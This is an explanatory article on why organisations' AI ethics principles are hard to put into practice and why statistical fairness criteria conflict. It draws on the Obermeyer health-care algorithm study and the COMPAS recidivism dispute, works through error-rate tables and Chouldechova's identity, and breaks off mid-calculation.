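# Why self-imposed AI ethics frameworks are hard to implement, and why fairness criteria conflict

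## What is an AI ethics framework, and how is the fairness of a decision system measured?

An AI ethics framework is a set of principles that an organisation adopts for its own artificial intelligence systems without being legally required to. Most are short public documents that list values such as transparency, privacy and fairness, with a sentence or two on what the organisation means by each. Some also include procedures, such as review by a committee or a checklist for developers.

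These documents matter most for high-stakes automated decisions, where a computer system makes or strongly shapes a decision about someone's liberty, income, job, credit or health. Courts use such software when setting bail, welfare offices when choosing whom to investigate, and employers when sorting applicants. Organisations nearly always list fairness among their principles, but statisticians have given the word several exact meanings, and anyone who wants to build a fair system has to choose among them.

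### Who wrote the principles, and how far they agree

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of AI ethics principles or guidelines and found that 88% had come out after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. Universities, professional societies, charities and international bodies had written most of the others. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34 of the 84, while no African or South American country had issued one of its own. Corrêa and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, later collected 200 documents, almost a third of them from 2018.

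Many of these texts advise people outside the organization that issued them. Of the 84 that Jobin and colleagues collected, only 24 were addressed to the issuer's own members, staff or close circle. Corrêa and colleagues classed 24% of their 200 as self-regulation, 56% as recommendations only, and 20% as proposals for state regulation. Self-imposed frameworks therefore make up perhaps a quarter of the literature, though they draw on the same principles as the rest.

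The principles are fairly consistent across frameworks. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) also cites a smaller review by Thilo Hagendorff, which found accountability, fairness and privacy in about 80% of 22 guidelines.

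The best-known attempt to boil the lists down is by Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*. They took six prominent documents containing 47 principles between them and sorted all 47 under five headings. Four of the headings come from medical ethics:

- beneficence, or doing good;
- non-maleficence;
- autonomy, which here means that people keep the power to decide, including the power to decide what to delegate to a machine;
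- justice.

They also added explicability, which requires both that people can understand how a system works and that someone is accountable for how it works.

The frameworks agree less than the counts suggest, because a count records only whether a word is present. Floridi and Cowls themselves warned that similar terms often have different meanings. In the Montreal Declaration, a 2017 Canadian initiative, justice meant eliminating all types of discrimination. The Asilomar principles, from a conference the same year, emphasized shared benefit and prosperity. The European Commission's ethics advisers wanted equal access to the benefits of AI and protection for social insurance. A lender could remove all discrimination from its scoring system without doing anything for shared prosperity.

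Corrêa and colleagues found that definitions of fairness varied in the same way. The Internet Society connected fairness with social and economic opportunity for everyone, while a New Zealand industry forum defined it as AI systems not causing unjust harm. Jobin and colleagues also found that private companies referred to discrimination far less often than to fairness or bias. This may be deliberate, since discrimination, unlike the other two terms, has an established body of law.

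Companies are still publishing AI principles, though more slowly. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* reports that 77 of 200 large technology companies had public AI principles. Nine had published them for the first time in 2025, compared with 19 in 2024. Only 24 of the 200 explained how they governed AI internally. Investors account for some of the change. The same organisation's *2025 AI CIC Progress Report* (2025) records that a coalition of investors and civil society groups targeted 44 companies, 19 of which published new principles between 2022 and 2024. Companies also make such pledges jointly. In February 2026, a group including Anthropic, Microsoft and SAP launched the Trusted Tech Alliance and agreed to five principles on matters such as transparent governance and secure development (Business Standard, 2026).

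A framework of this sort differs from a law, such as the European Union's AI Act, which binds everyone within its scope and which a regulator or court can enforce. It also differs from a technical standard, which is a detailed specification from a standards body, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Following a standard is usually optional too, but an outsider can check whether an organisation meets each requirement. Principles seldom allow that, and Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, observed that very few systems existed to check compliance with the guides then in circulation. A framework written by a government is not automatically binding. Australia's ethics framework of April 2019 contains eight principles, and *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace* records that federal and state governments took it up, but following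 guidelines of this kind remains mostly optional. Anti-discrimination law applies to employers and lenders whether or not they have published any principles.

Computing researchers have tried to make the principles measurable. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) reviews 257 papers that propose ways to assess an AI system against the eleven principles Jobin and colleagues identified. Fairness measurements start from the steps a system takes to reach a decision.

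### From records to a decision

A court deciding whether to release a defendant before trial might use a prediction tool. The tool's developer begins with data on past defendants' ages, charges and earlier arrests, and on what happened after their release. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) points out that a criminal record can carry forward earlier unjust treatment by the police or other institutions, even if the model doesn't use race or gender.

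Next the developer picks a target variable, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. This is often a stand-in for what the model's users want to know. A judge wants to know whether the defendant will commit a crime, but court data record arrests. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) accordingly describes such tools as predicting future arrest. Where police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, arrest rates do not accurately reflect crime rates.

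The model uses the data and the target variable to produce a risk score, a number that expresses how likely the outcome is for a given person. The score describes people with the same recorded features as a group. If 30 of every 100 past defendants with certain recorded features were arrested again, an accurate model gives every new defendant with those features a score of 0.3, although each of them either will or will not be arrested again. Differences between them that are not recorded do not affect the score.

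To turn a score into a decision, someone has to set a threshold, the score above which the system flags a person as high risk. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people who will be arrested but also flags more of those who will not. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so statistics alone can't determine it. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates for criminal justice in which missing a person who reoffends is 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging one who does not. Two courts could choose different figures from that range and set very different thresholds for the same model.

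A judge or caseworker then makes the decision. In most of these settings the score is one input among several, and they can depart from it. At a bail hearing, a flag may lead to jail. Chouldechova contrasts this with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which US federal courts use in supervising people after conviction. There, a high score is meant to bring help in reducing risk, so it may count as a benefit. The same error can therefore harm a person in one setting and help them in the other.

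### The four outcomes of a yes/no prediction

Once the threshold is set, every case ends in one of four ways. If the system flags a person, the case is a true positive when the person has the outcome and a false positive when they do not. If the system does not flag the person, the case is a false negative when they have the outcome and a true negative when they do not. "Positive" means only that the outcome occurs, even when it is unwelcome.

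The table below applies one invented system to two groups of 1,000 people.

| | How to calculate it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | with the outcome, flagged | 300 | 120 |
| False negatives | with the outcome, not flagged | 200 | 80 |
| False positives | without the outcome, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives | without the outcome, not flagged | 400 | 760 |
| Base rate | everyone with the outcome ÷ whole group | 50% | 20% |
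| Share flagged | everyone flagged ÷ whole group | 40% | 16% |
| Positive predictive value | true positives ÷ everyone flagged | 75% | 75% |
| False negative rate | false negatives ÷ everyone with the outcome | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ everyone without the outcome | 20% | 5% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. It describes the group, not the system. Here it is 50% in Group A and 20% in Group B.

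The last three rows differ in what they divide by, and much of the argument over fairness comes from that difference. Positive predictive value divides by the number of people flagged. Of the 400 people flagged in Group A, 300 have the outcome, and of the 160 flagged in Group B, 120 do. This is the figure that matters to an official handling a flagged case, who does not know how it will turn out. The false negative rate divides by the number of people who have the outcome, and the false positive rate by the number who do not. Both describe the system from the point of view of the people it judges. Among people who do not have the outcome, one in five in Group A is flagged, compared with one in twenty in Group B.

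An official could therefore correctly say that a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups, while a wrongly flagged member of Group A could correctly reply that innocent people in Group A are four times as likely to be flagged as innocent people in the other group.

### Three criteria of fairness

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that removing race, sex and similar attributes from the data is an ineffective way to make decisions fair, because other recorded features can usually stand in for the missing ones. Researchers therefore compare results across groups, and they have proposed many ways to do so. Berk and colleagues counted at least six kinds of fairness in 2017, and Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) also use six definitions in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Most of the debate concerns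 three criteria.

Let G be a person's group and S their risk score. Let Y be 1 if the person has the outcome and 0 if not, and let Ŷ be 1 if the system flags the person and 0 if not. Then P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the system flags a person, given that the person is in Group A.

**Demographic parity**, also known as statistical parity, holds when the system flags or selects every group at the same rate:

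P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

This criterion protects groups from bearing unequal shares of a burden or receiving unequal shares of an opportunity. Its formula does not include Y, which is an advantage if the records of who had the outcome are distorted, because the distortion cannot affect the test. Omitting Y also leads to two objections from Hardt and colleagues. An employer could pass the test by picking well-qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages matched. And a flawless predictor would fail whenever base rates differ. In the table, it would flag 50% of Group A and 20% of Group B. The actual system flags 40% and 16%, so it fails as well. Chouldechova considers the criterion well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

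**Equal error rates**, which Hardt and colleagues call equalised odds, holds when both the false positive rate and the false negative rate are the same in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

This criterion protects individuals. Two people who will behave the same way should face the same risk of a mistake, whichever group they belong to. A perfect predictor always meets this criterion because it makes no mistakes. The system in the table satisfies the second line, where the rate is 40% in each group, but not the first, where the rates are 20% and 5%.

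Hardt and colleagues also offer a weaker version, equal opportunity, which covers only the people with the good outcome. In lending, it requires that borrowers who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. Where a flag is a burden, the people with the good outcome are those who will not be arrested, so equal opportunity requires equal false positive rates. The system in the table fails that too. Kleinberg and colleagues use a version that needs no threshold. It requires the average score to be the same in both groups among people without the outcome (balance for the negative class) and among people with it (balance for the positive class).

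**Calibration within groups** concerns the score itself. It holds when people with a given score have the outcome at the rate the score states, in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every score s

Calibration requires that about 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 turn out to have the outcome, in both Group A and Group B. Chouldechova requires only that the rates match between groups, not that they equal the score, which suits tools that score people from 1 to 10. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that if a score of 0.3 meant 20% in one group and 40% in the other, a judge would have a clear incentive to interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's group. But calibration alone doesn't ensure that a score is useful. If 50% of Group A and 20% of Group B have the outcome, scoring every member of Group A 0.5 and every member of Group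 B 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help a judge distinguish between members of the same group.

Calibration is different from equal positive predictive value, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity. Predictive parity compares only the overall outcome rates of people above a threshold, so a well-calibrated score can fail it if the groups' scores are spread differently above that threshold. Predictive parity also does not guarantee calibration. In the table, a flag means a 75% chance of the outcome in both groups, but the absence of a flag means a 33% chance in Group A (200 of 600 people) and just under 10% in Group B (80 of 840). A judge who saw only the labels could therefore trust "high risk" equally for both groups, but not "low risk". The scores behind the flags might still be calibrated, but the table does not include them.

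## Why does an ethical principle not tell an engineer what to build?

A principle such as fairness gives an engineer an aim, but the engineer must still decide which data to use, what to predict and whom to flag. In medicine, "do no harm" likewise does not settle whether a doctor should offer a painful treatment that will probably fail, yet most doctors work within fairly clear rules. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that AI principles probably won't work as well as medical ones, even though Floridi and Cowls could sort them largely under the headings of medical ethics. He argues that medical principles depend on four things that AI development lacks: common aims and duties to the people affected, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

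### The comparison with medicine

Doctors and patients ultimately want the same thing, the patient's health. The law reinforces this with a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act in the best interests of someone who depends on your expertise. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. A company builds a sentencing tool and a court buys it to use on defendants, but the company's main legal duty is to its shareholders. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes designing conversational agents as fiduciaries for their users, which suggests that developers still don't owe users such a duty. The proposal would not help defendants or benefit claimants much, since they are not the users.

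Medical norms took a long time to develop. In its first code, in 1847, the American Medical Association told doctors to do patients good in a rather paternalistic way, and respect for patients' own choices came later. Scandals forced some of the changes. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research, including the Tuskegee syphilis study. By comparison, Mittelstadt found the codes of the two largest computing associations short and theoretical. Developers may still disagree about whether ethics is their job. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. One developer told them that ethical questions belong to whoever applies a technology, because its creator can't know how people will use it. That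 is one person's opinion, but a computing association could do little about it because, as Mittelstadt points out, people it expels can still practise.

Hospitals also have ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents. Doctors seldom reason directly from the principles, because hospital policies already incorporate them. AI developers now have plenty of methods too. For example, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) set out a three-step procedure for defence systems in *From AI ethics principles to practices*, in which an independent ethics board interprets the principles. But Mittelstadt complained about a lack of proven methods, and there is still little proof that the available ones work. Sanderson, Lu and colleagues (2022) repeated the complaint three years later in *Towards Implementing Responsible AI*, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel still describe a substantial literature on the difficulty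 of applying the principles.

Accountability has changed most since 2019, when Mittelstadt could point to little beyond data protection law. The European Union's AI Act has since begun to take effect, and regulators have applied older laws to algorithms. But legal requirements also need interpretation. Moats notes in *The Narrowing of Values* that the Act has seven high-level principles of its own, including "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", and someone still has to work out what those words require of a particular system.

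Ethical principles would be hard to turn into designs even if AI development had all of medicine's institutions. Mittelstadt describes fairness and dignity as "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people can sincerely and rationally disagree about what they require. Each step, from principle to norm and from norm to technical requirement, takes a value judgement as well as facts about the technology and its setting. Agreement on a principle therefore does not justify the requirement derived from it. Most published frameworks include fairness, for example, but a developer cannot defend a particular design by citing them.

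A common reply is that principles were only meant as a starting point. They give people a shared vocabulary and prompt them to ask questions they would otherwise skip. They can also change a profession's culture, as respect for autonomy did in medicine, where doctors used to assume they knew best. Detailed rules then work better, because people follow rules more willingly when they believe in the reasons for them.

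Mittelstadt would accept some of this, since he ends by saying that the work of AI ethics is only beginning. But he cites a meta-analysis which found that a code of conduct made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless the organisation built it into its culture and actively enforced it. He also cites a study which found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery had little effect on software engineers' everyday decisions. A company that publishes principles and stops there gets the reputational benefit with almost no effort. The argument that principles are a starting point is therefore a good defence of principles, but not of organisations that never go further.

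### From the word "fair" to a working system

The choices that follow are easiest to see in a real system. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that American health systems use to find patients for care-management programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex needs. The tool uses a patient's insurance claims from one year to produce a risk score for the next. With access that outsiders rarely get, the researchers obtained the tool's inputs and scores, along with later health records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

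A hospital that wants such a programme to be fair has to decide whose outcomes count. The organisation paying for the nurses may reasonably want to prevent the largest bills, while patients want to be healthier. If the hospital aims to save money, it will look for people likely to have expensive emergencies, but if it aims to improve health, it will look for the sickest people, including those whose illnesses cost little because nobody is treating them properly.

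The developer then needs a target variable, and this one chose total medical cost. The choice was defensible because sick people generally cost more, insurers record costs carefully, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to judge the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms. The number of a patient's active chronic conditions would have been equally defensible.

The two targets were far from interchangeable. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Yet the scores were roughly calibrated for cost, the tool's official target. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

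Hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers identified in earlier research, including transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how much care Black patients needed.

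The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method and leaving race out of the inputs each time. They changed only what the model predicted, to isolate the effect of that choice. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target variable | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
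|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group in line for extra help. The drawback was that the new top group accounted for less of the hospital's spending. Whether that matters depends on the earlier decision about whose outcomes count.

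A better-known figure from the study, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes instead from a simulation using the original scores. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation relied on illnesses recorded in the year being forecast, which would not be available when a model makes its forecast, so a hospital should not expect a new target to produce a change that large.

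The developer then has to choose the data. Insurance claims are plentiful and standardised, but they only cover care that somebody billed for. Health records add test results, such as blood sugar, that show more directly how ill a patient is. The developer can also train on national data, which gives the model more examples, or on one hospital's data, which fits local patients better. The original tool used a national dataset, and 17.7% of the patients it placed above the 97th percentile were Black. The figure for the researchers' own cost model, trained on the hospital's data, was 14.1%, but it covers only the third of the data they had held back for testing.

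A fairness test also requires choosing which groups to compare. Obermeyer and colleagues put everyone who identified as Black in one group, and in the other put only White patients who reported no other race or ethnicity. This let them make a clear comparison on one historically important difference, but they acknowledged that it could not detect problems affecting combinations of identities. A hospital that compared Black women with White men, or poor patients with rich ones, would run a different test and might correct a different system.

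The choice of metric could have changed whether this tool was judged fair. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so a team testing for demographic parity would have found that the tool selected them at a higher rate than White patients. A team checking calibration against cost would have found almost nothing wrong. Only a comparison with actual illness revealed the problem. The researchers chose that comparison because the tool's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* also warns against applying standard metrics in health care without regard to context, because patient populations and the consequences of errors differ.

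The hospital then set two thresholds. The system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors for consideration. A hospital using only the higher threshold would put forward about 3 in every 100 patients and could give each a lot of attention. One using only the lower threshold would put forward 45, so it would be less likely to miss someone, but its doctors would have far more cases to review.

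Finally, the hospital decides what a flag triggers. Automatic enrolment is quick and treats patients with equal scores equally. Referral lets a doctor consider information that the score leaves out, but in this case doctors corrected very few of the tool's mistakes. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from among those with similar scores. If the hospital had enrolled the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions, 29.2% would have been Black.

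### What happened after the study

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed them by repeating the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758, without any change to the other inputs or the training process. When the study came out, they were planning to include such improvements in a future version.

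New York's financial and health departments responded within a day. On 25 October 2019, they wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the tool as Impact Pro. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* reports that they told the company to prove the algorithm unbiased or stop using it, and said that state law bars insurers from relying on discriminatory algorithms. According to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, the letter called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not". Because the departments relied on state law, they did not have to show that UnitedHealth had broken an ethical promise.

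Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems consider much more than cost when they select patients. The enrolment figures weaken that defence, because doctors at the hospital had other information and it changed the Black share of enrolled patients by only about one percentage point. Other hospitals may have done better, but the study covered enrolment at just one.

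### When one principle gets in the way of another

Even a team that has agreed on what fairness means may find that it conflicts with another of the team's principles, such as privacy. The health-care tool did not use race, and the researchers found the bias only because the hospital had recorded the race patients identified as. A company that refuses to collect such data respects its customers' privacy, but it cannot run the same test.

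One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees designed a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation. The team assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, does not collect IP addresses, and resets after two hours without activity. These sensible protections probably also leave the team with little evidence on whether the chatbot serves some nationalities worse than others.

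Explainability can conflict with accuracy, because simple models are easier to follow but complex ones sometimes predict better. Sanderson and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency about the government's eight AI principles. Two of them had read the same summary of the principles but viewed explainability differently. One described projects where the team had chosen an explainable model that performed slightly worse, because users needed to understand the reasons for a prediction. The other thought people want explainability only until they have seen that a system works.

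The interviewees mentioned other conflicts. Aggregating records protects privacy but can make a model less reliable. Restricting the variety in a dataset makes a pattern easier to find but sacrifices some fairness. Engineering can ease some of these tensions. Federated learning, for example, lets several institutions train a model together without handing over their data. More often, Sanderson and colleagues found, teams put one principle ahead of the others without gathering the people affected to weigh the benefits and risks. Because the principles aren't ranked, whoever is making the design decision chooses which one takes priority.

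### What toolkits and checklists can settle

Developers want practical help. In the survey of 54 practitioners by Morley and colleagues, 13% had used ethical design specifications, while 28% said they would find them useful. For codes of conduct, the figures were about 20% and 24%. The sample was small and recruited through social media and mailing lists, but the results suggest that general guidance had come closer to meeting demand than specific guidance had.

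Software toolkits are the most specific form of help. Given a target, a set of groups and a metric, a toolkit can calculate whether a system passes. Choosing those three things is harder to automate, although some newer tools help. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes one called AEquity, which was tested on the cost problem that Obermeyer and colleagues had found. Using 1,024 patient records, the tool compared three possible targets and helped identify the one that produced the least racial bias. Someone still had to propose chronic conditions as a candidate target and decide that race was the comparison that mattered. Many tools also come with little advice on how to use or adapt them, according to research by Daniel Schiff and colleagues that Gupta (2021) cites in *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI*.

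Checklists and question-based methods work earlier in the process. They can prompt a team to consider who might be harmed, and they leave a record that someone asked. But for the health-care tool, a team could have answered "yes" to "is the score calibrated across racial groups?" with good evidence, because the score was calibrated for cost. The assessments that Sanderson and colleagues heard about were also usually done only once, even though a system may keep learning from new data. According to Mittelstadt, design methods that bring ethicists and affected people into development organise a discussion of values, but they can't guarantee that the finished system reflects that discussion, and it is hard to measure how far it does.

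### Is there really a "gap" between principles and practice?

Do-Ngoc and Carmel think people work out what an ethical principle means while dealing with particular data, users and technical problems, and that their profession and employer influence which problems they notice at all. Most of this literature describes a gap between principles and practice, caused by a failure of will, skill or tools. Do-Ngoc and Carmel find this description misleading because it assumes that people start with a finished principle and then apply it.

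They chose anti-trafficking work because nearly everyone in it is committed to a good cause, so indifference to ethics is a poor explanation for what goes wrong. But their interviewees understood privacy in conflicting ways. The chatbot designer thought any trace of a user endangered that user. An investigator who worked with dark-web intelligence saw traces as the way to find victims, and thought of privacy mainly as keeping the collected data secure. A third interviewee, who built tools for police and border agencies, accepted linking personal data but not identifying individuals. It is hard to say which of them had failed to put the principle of privacy into practice.

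Moats describes something similar in the making of public AI registers for Helsinki and Amsterdam. A Finnish start-up wanted to put transparency into practice and settled on a website where developers would disclose information about their systems. By the end, the meaning of transparency had narrowed to self-reporting, which all the parties could accept, although no one had abandoned the principle. Moats thinks some narrowing is unavoidable and suggests asking whether outsiders can still get it reversed.

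Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four points at which an ethical concern can be lost. People may not notice it, may judge that something else matters more, may lack the power to act on it, or may act on it without changing the working system. Each needs a different remedy; ethics training, for example, will not help a developer who already sees the problem but has no authority to fix it. They also want teams to record the reasoning behind technical choices, including what they decided not to collect or infer, because a review of the finished system would miss those decisions.

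The health-care algorithm fits this account well. Cost was the industry's usual target, and choosing it looked like a technical matter, so the concern was lost at the stage of perception. Nothing suggests that the developer held a principle of racial fairness and then neglected it. The evidence for the broader theory is thinner, because it consists of 14 people's descriptions of their own work in one unusual field. The researchers did not watch systems being built or speak to survivors of trafficking. Some of the interviews also fit the older picture. One participant, who was developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea, knew that the work required long contact with the people it would affect. The fellowship funding the work did not provide the money or connections for this, and the prototype was never finished.

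## Why could the COMPAS risk score not be fair in both senses at once?

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In 2016, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial bias. Northpointe, the company that makes it (now Equivant), replied that the scores meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. Both sides had figures that supported their claims, and both measured the same outcome in the same people, whereas the verdict on the health-care algorithm depended on whether one measured cost or illness. ProPublica and Northpointe were testing for different kinds of fairness, and a tool that makes mistakes usually can't satisfy both when one group has a higher rearrest rate than the other.

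### The dispute over Broward County

In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they enter jail. The software then scores each defendant's risk of a new offence from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Long (2020) notes in *Fairness in machine learning* that race is not an input and that, according to the company, the pretrial prediction uses only six features.

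ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters tested the score. A Florida sheriff's office gave them the scores of everyone it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and looked up their criminal records to 1 April 2016, matching them by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases at random and found errors in 3.75%. They counted someone as a recidivist, or reoffender, if the police arrested them for a new offence within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing.

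The main comparison covered 7,214 defendants, including 3,696 who were Black and 2,454 who were white. The reporters treated a medium or high score as a flag. The table gives their counts and the rates calculated from them.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, flagged (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, not flagged (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, flagged (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
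| No new arrest, not flagged (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, concluded from COMPAS's error rates that the software was "biased against blacks". Among defendants who were not rearrested, it had flagged Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. Among those who were rearrested, it had given white people low scores far more often than Black people.

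Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias, based on the measure in the last row of the table. A flag was right 63% of the time for Black defendants and 59% for white ones, so a judge could read it in much the same way for both. Chouldechova confirmed that the score satisfied predictive parity at this threshold and higher ones, and that it was roughly calibrated by race. ProPublica had itself found that the score ranked people about equally well in both groups. Among both Black and white defendants, it ranked the higher-risk person in a pair first about 62% of the time.

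The score was only roughly calibrated by race. In the same counts, Black defendants with a low score had a 35% chance of a new arrest, compared with 29% for white defendants. The score was much further from calibration between men and women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. A judge who treated those ratings alike would have overestimated the danger from women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it. The company's defence therefore holds for race, the subject of the accusation, but not for every pair of groups.

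### How well the figures stand up

Some critics objected that a medium score shouldn't count as a flag. ProPublica counted it because Northpointe's own guide for practitioners said that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies than low ones. The disparity also remained when the reporters counted only high scores. The false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew.

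A more serious objection is that Black defendants in the data may have had longer criminal records, which could explain their higher scores. Chouldechova tested this on defendants with no new arrest. The odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones before any adjustment, and 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, number of earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. These factors therefore explain only part of the gap. Since race isn't an input, the rest presumably comes from other information the software uses, or from the simple way the regression handles age and past offences.

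The reporters also made a mistake in preparing the data, which went unnoticed for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting the dates when people were scored. The records stopped on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly dropped these people if they had not been arrested again, but kept them if they had. This left 998 recidivists in the file who should have been dropped, and raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%.

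With those people removed, the base rates fall to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and the positive predictive values fall to 55% and 49%. False positive rates don't change, because they count only people without a new arrest, whom the mistake did not affect. False negative rates hardly change, because the extra recidivists had similar scores to the others. ProPublica's main finding therefore holds despite its error. Northpointe had analysed the same file without spotting the problem, and the correction makes its product look worse. Across all defendants, 48% of those flagged had no new arrest within two years, rather than 39%.

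Chouldechova calculated how defendants would be affected by a simple rule that adds a fixed amount to the penalty of everyone flagged. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average penalties equals the added penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added 12 months, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants with no new arrest. She also simulated sentences using ranges modelled on Pennsylvania's guidelines. In the simulation, Black defendants received longer sentences at every level of charge except the most serious, where the sample was small.

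Those sentences are hypothetical, and courts don't have to follow the score. Barenstein says it is unclear how much judges rely on it when setting bail, but cites a working paper by Cowgill that found a noticeable effect at the boundaries between risk categories.

### Why equal predictive values lead to unequal error rates

Northpointe could not have fixed the error rates by building the same kind of tool more carefully. Chouldechova showed this with an equation that follows from the four possible outcomes of a yes/no prediction.

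In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have the outcome and (1 − p)N do not. FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate and PPV is the positive predictive value.

- The system flags a share 1 − FNR of the people with the outcome, so there are (1 − FNR) × pN true positives.
- It flags a share FPR of the people without the outcome, so there are FPR × (1 − p)N false positives.
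- Among everyone flagged, a share PPV have the outcome and a share 1 − PPV do not. The number of false positives divided by the number of true positives is therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Putting the counts into that last ratio gives:

[FPR × (1 − p)] / [(1 − FNR) × p] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

The group's size has cancelled out. Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

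The derivation doesn't depend on how the system works, so it holds for any flag applied to any group, including one that a judge applies from instinct. The term p/(1 − p) is the odds of the outcome, which no designer controls. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different odds, their false positive rates must differ in the same ratio as the odds.

The invented system with Groups A and B shows this cleanly. Both groups have a PPV of 75% and an FNR of 40%, but their base rates are 50% and 20%:

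Group A: (0.5/0.5) × (0.25/0.75) × 0.6 = 0.20

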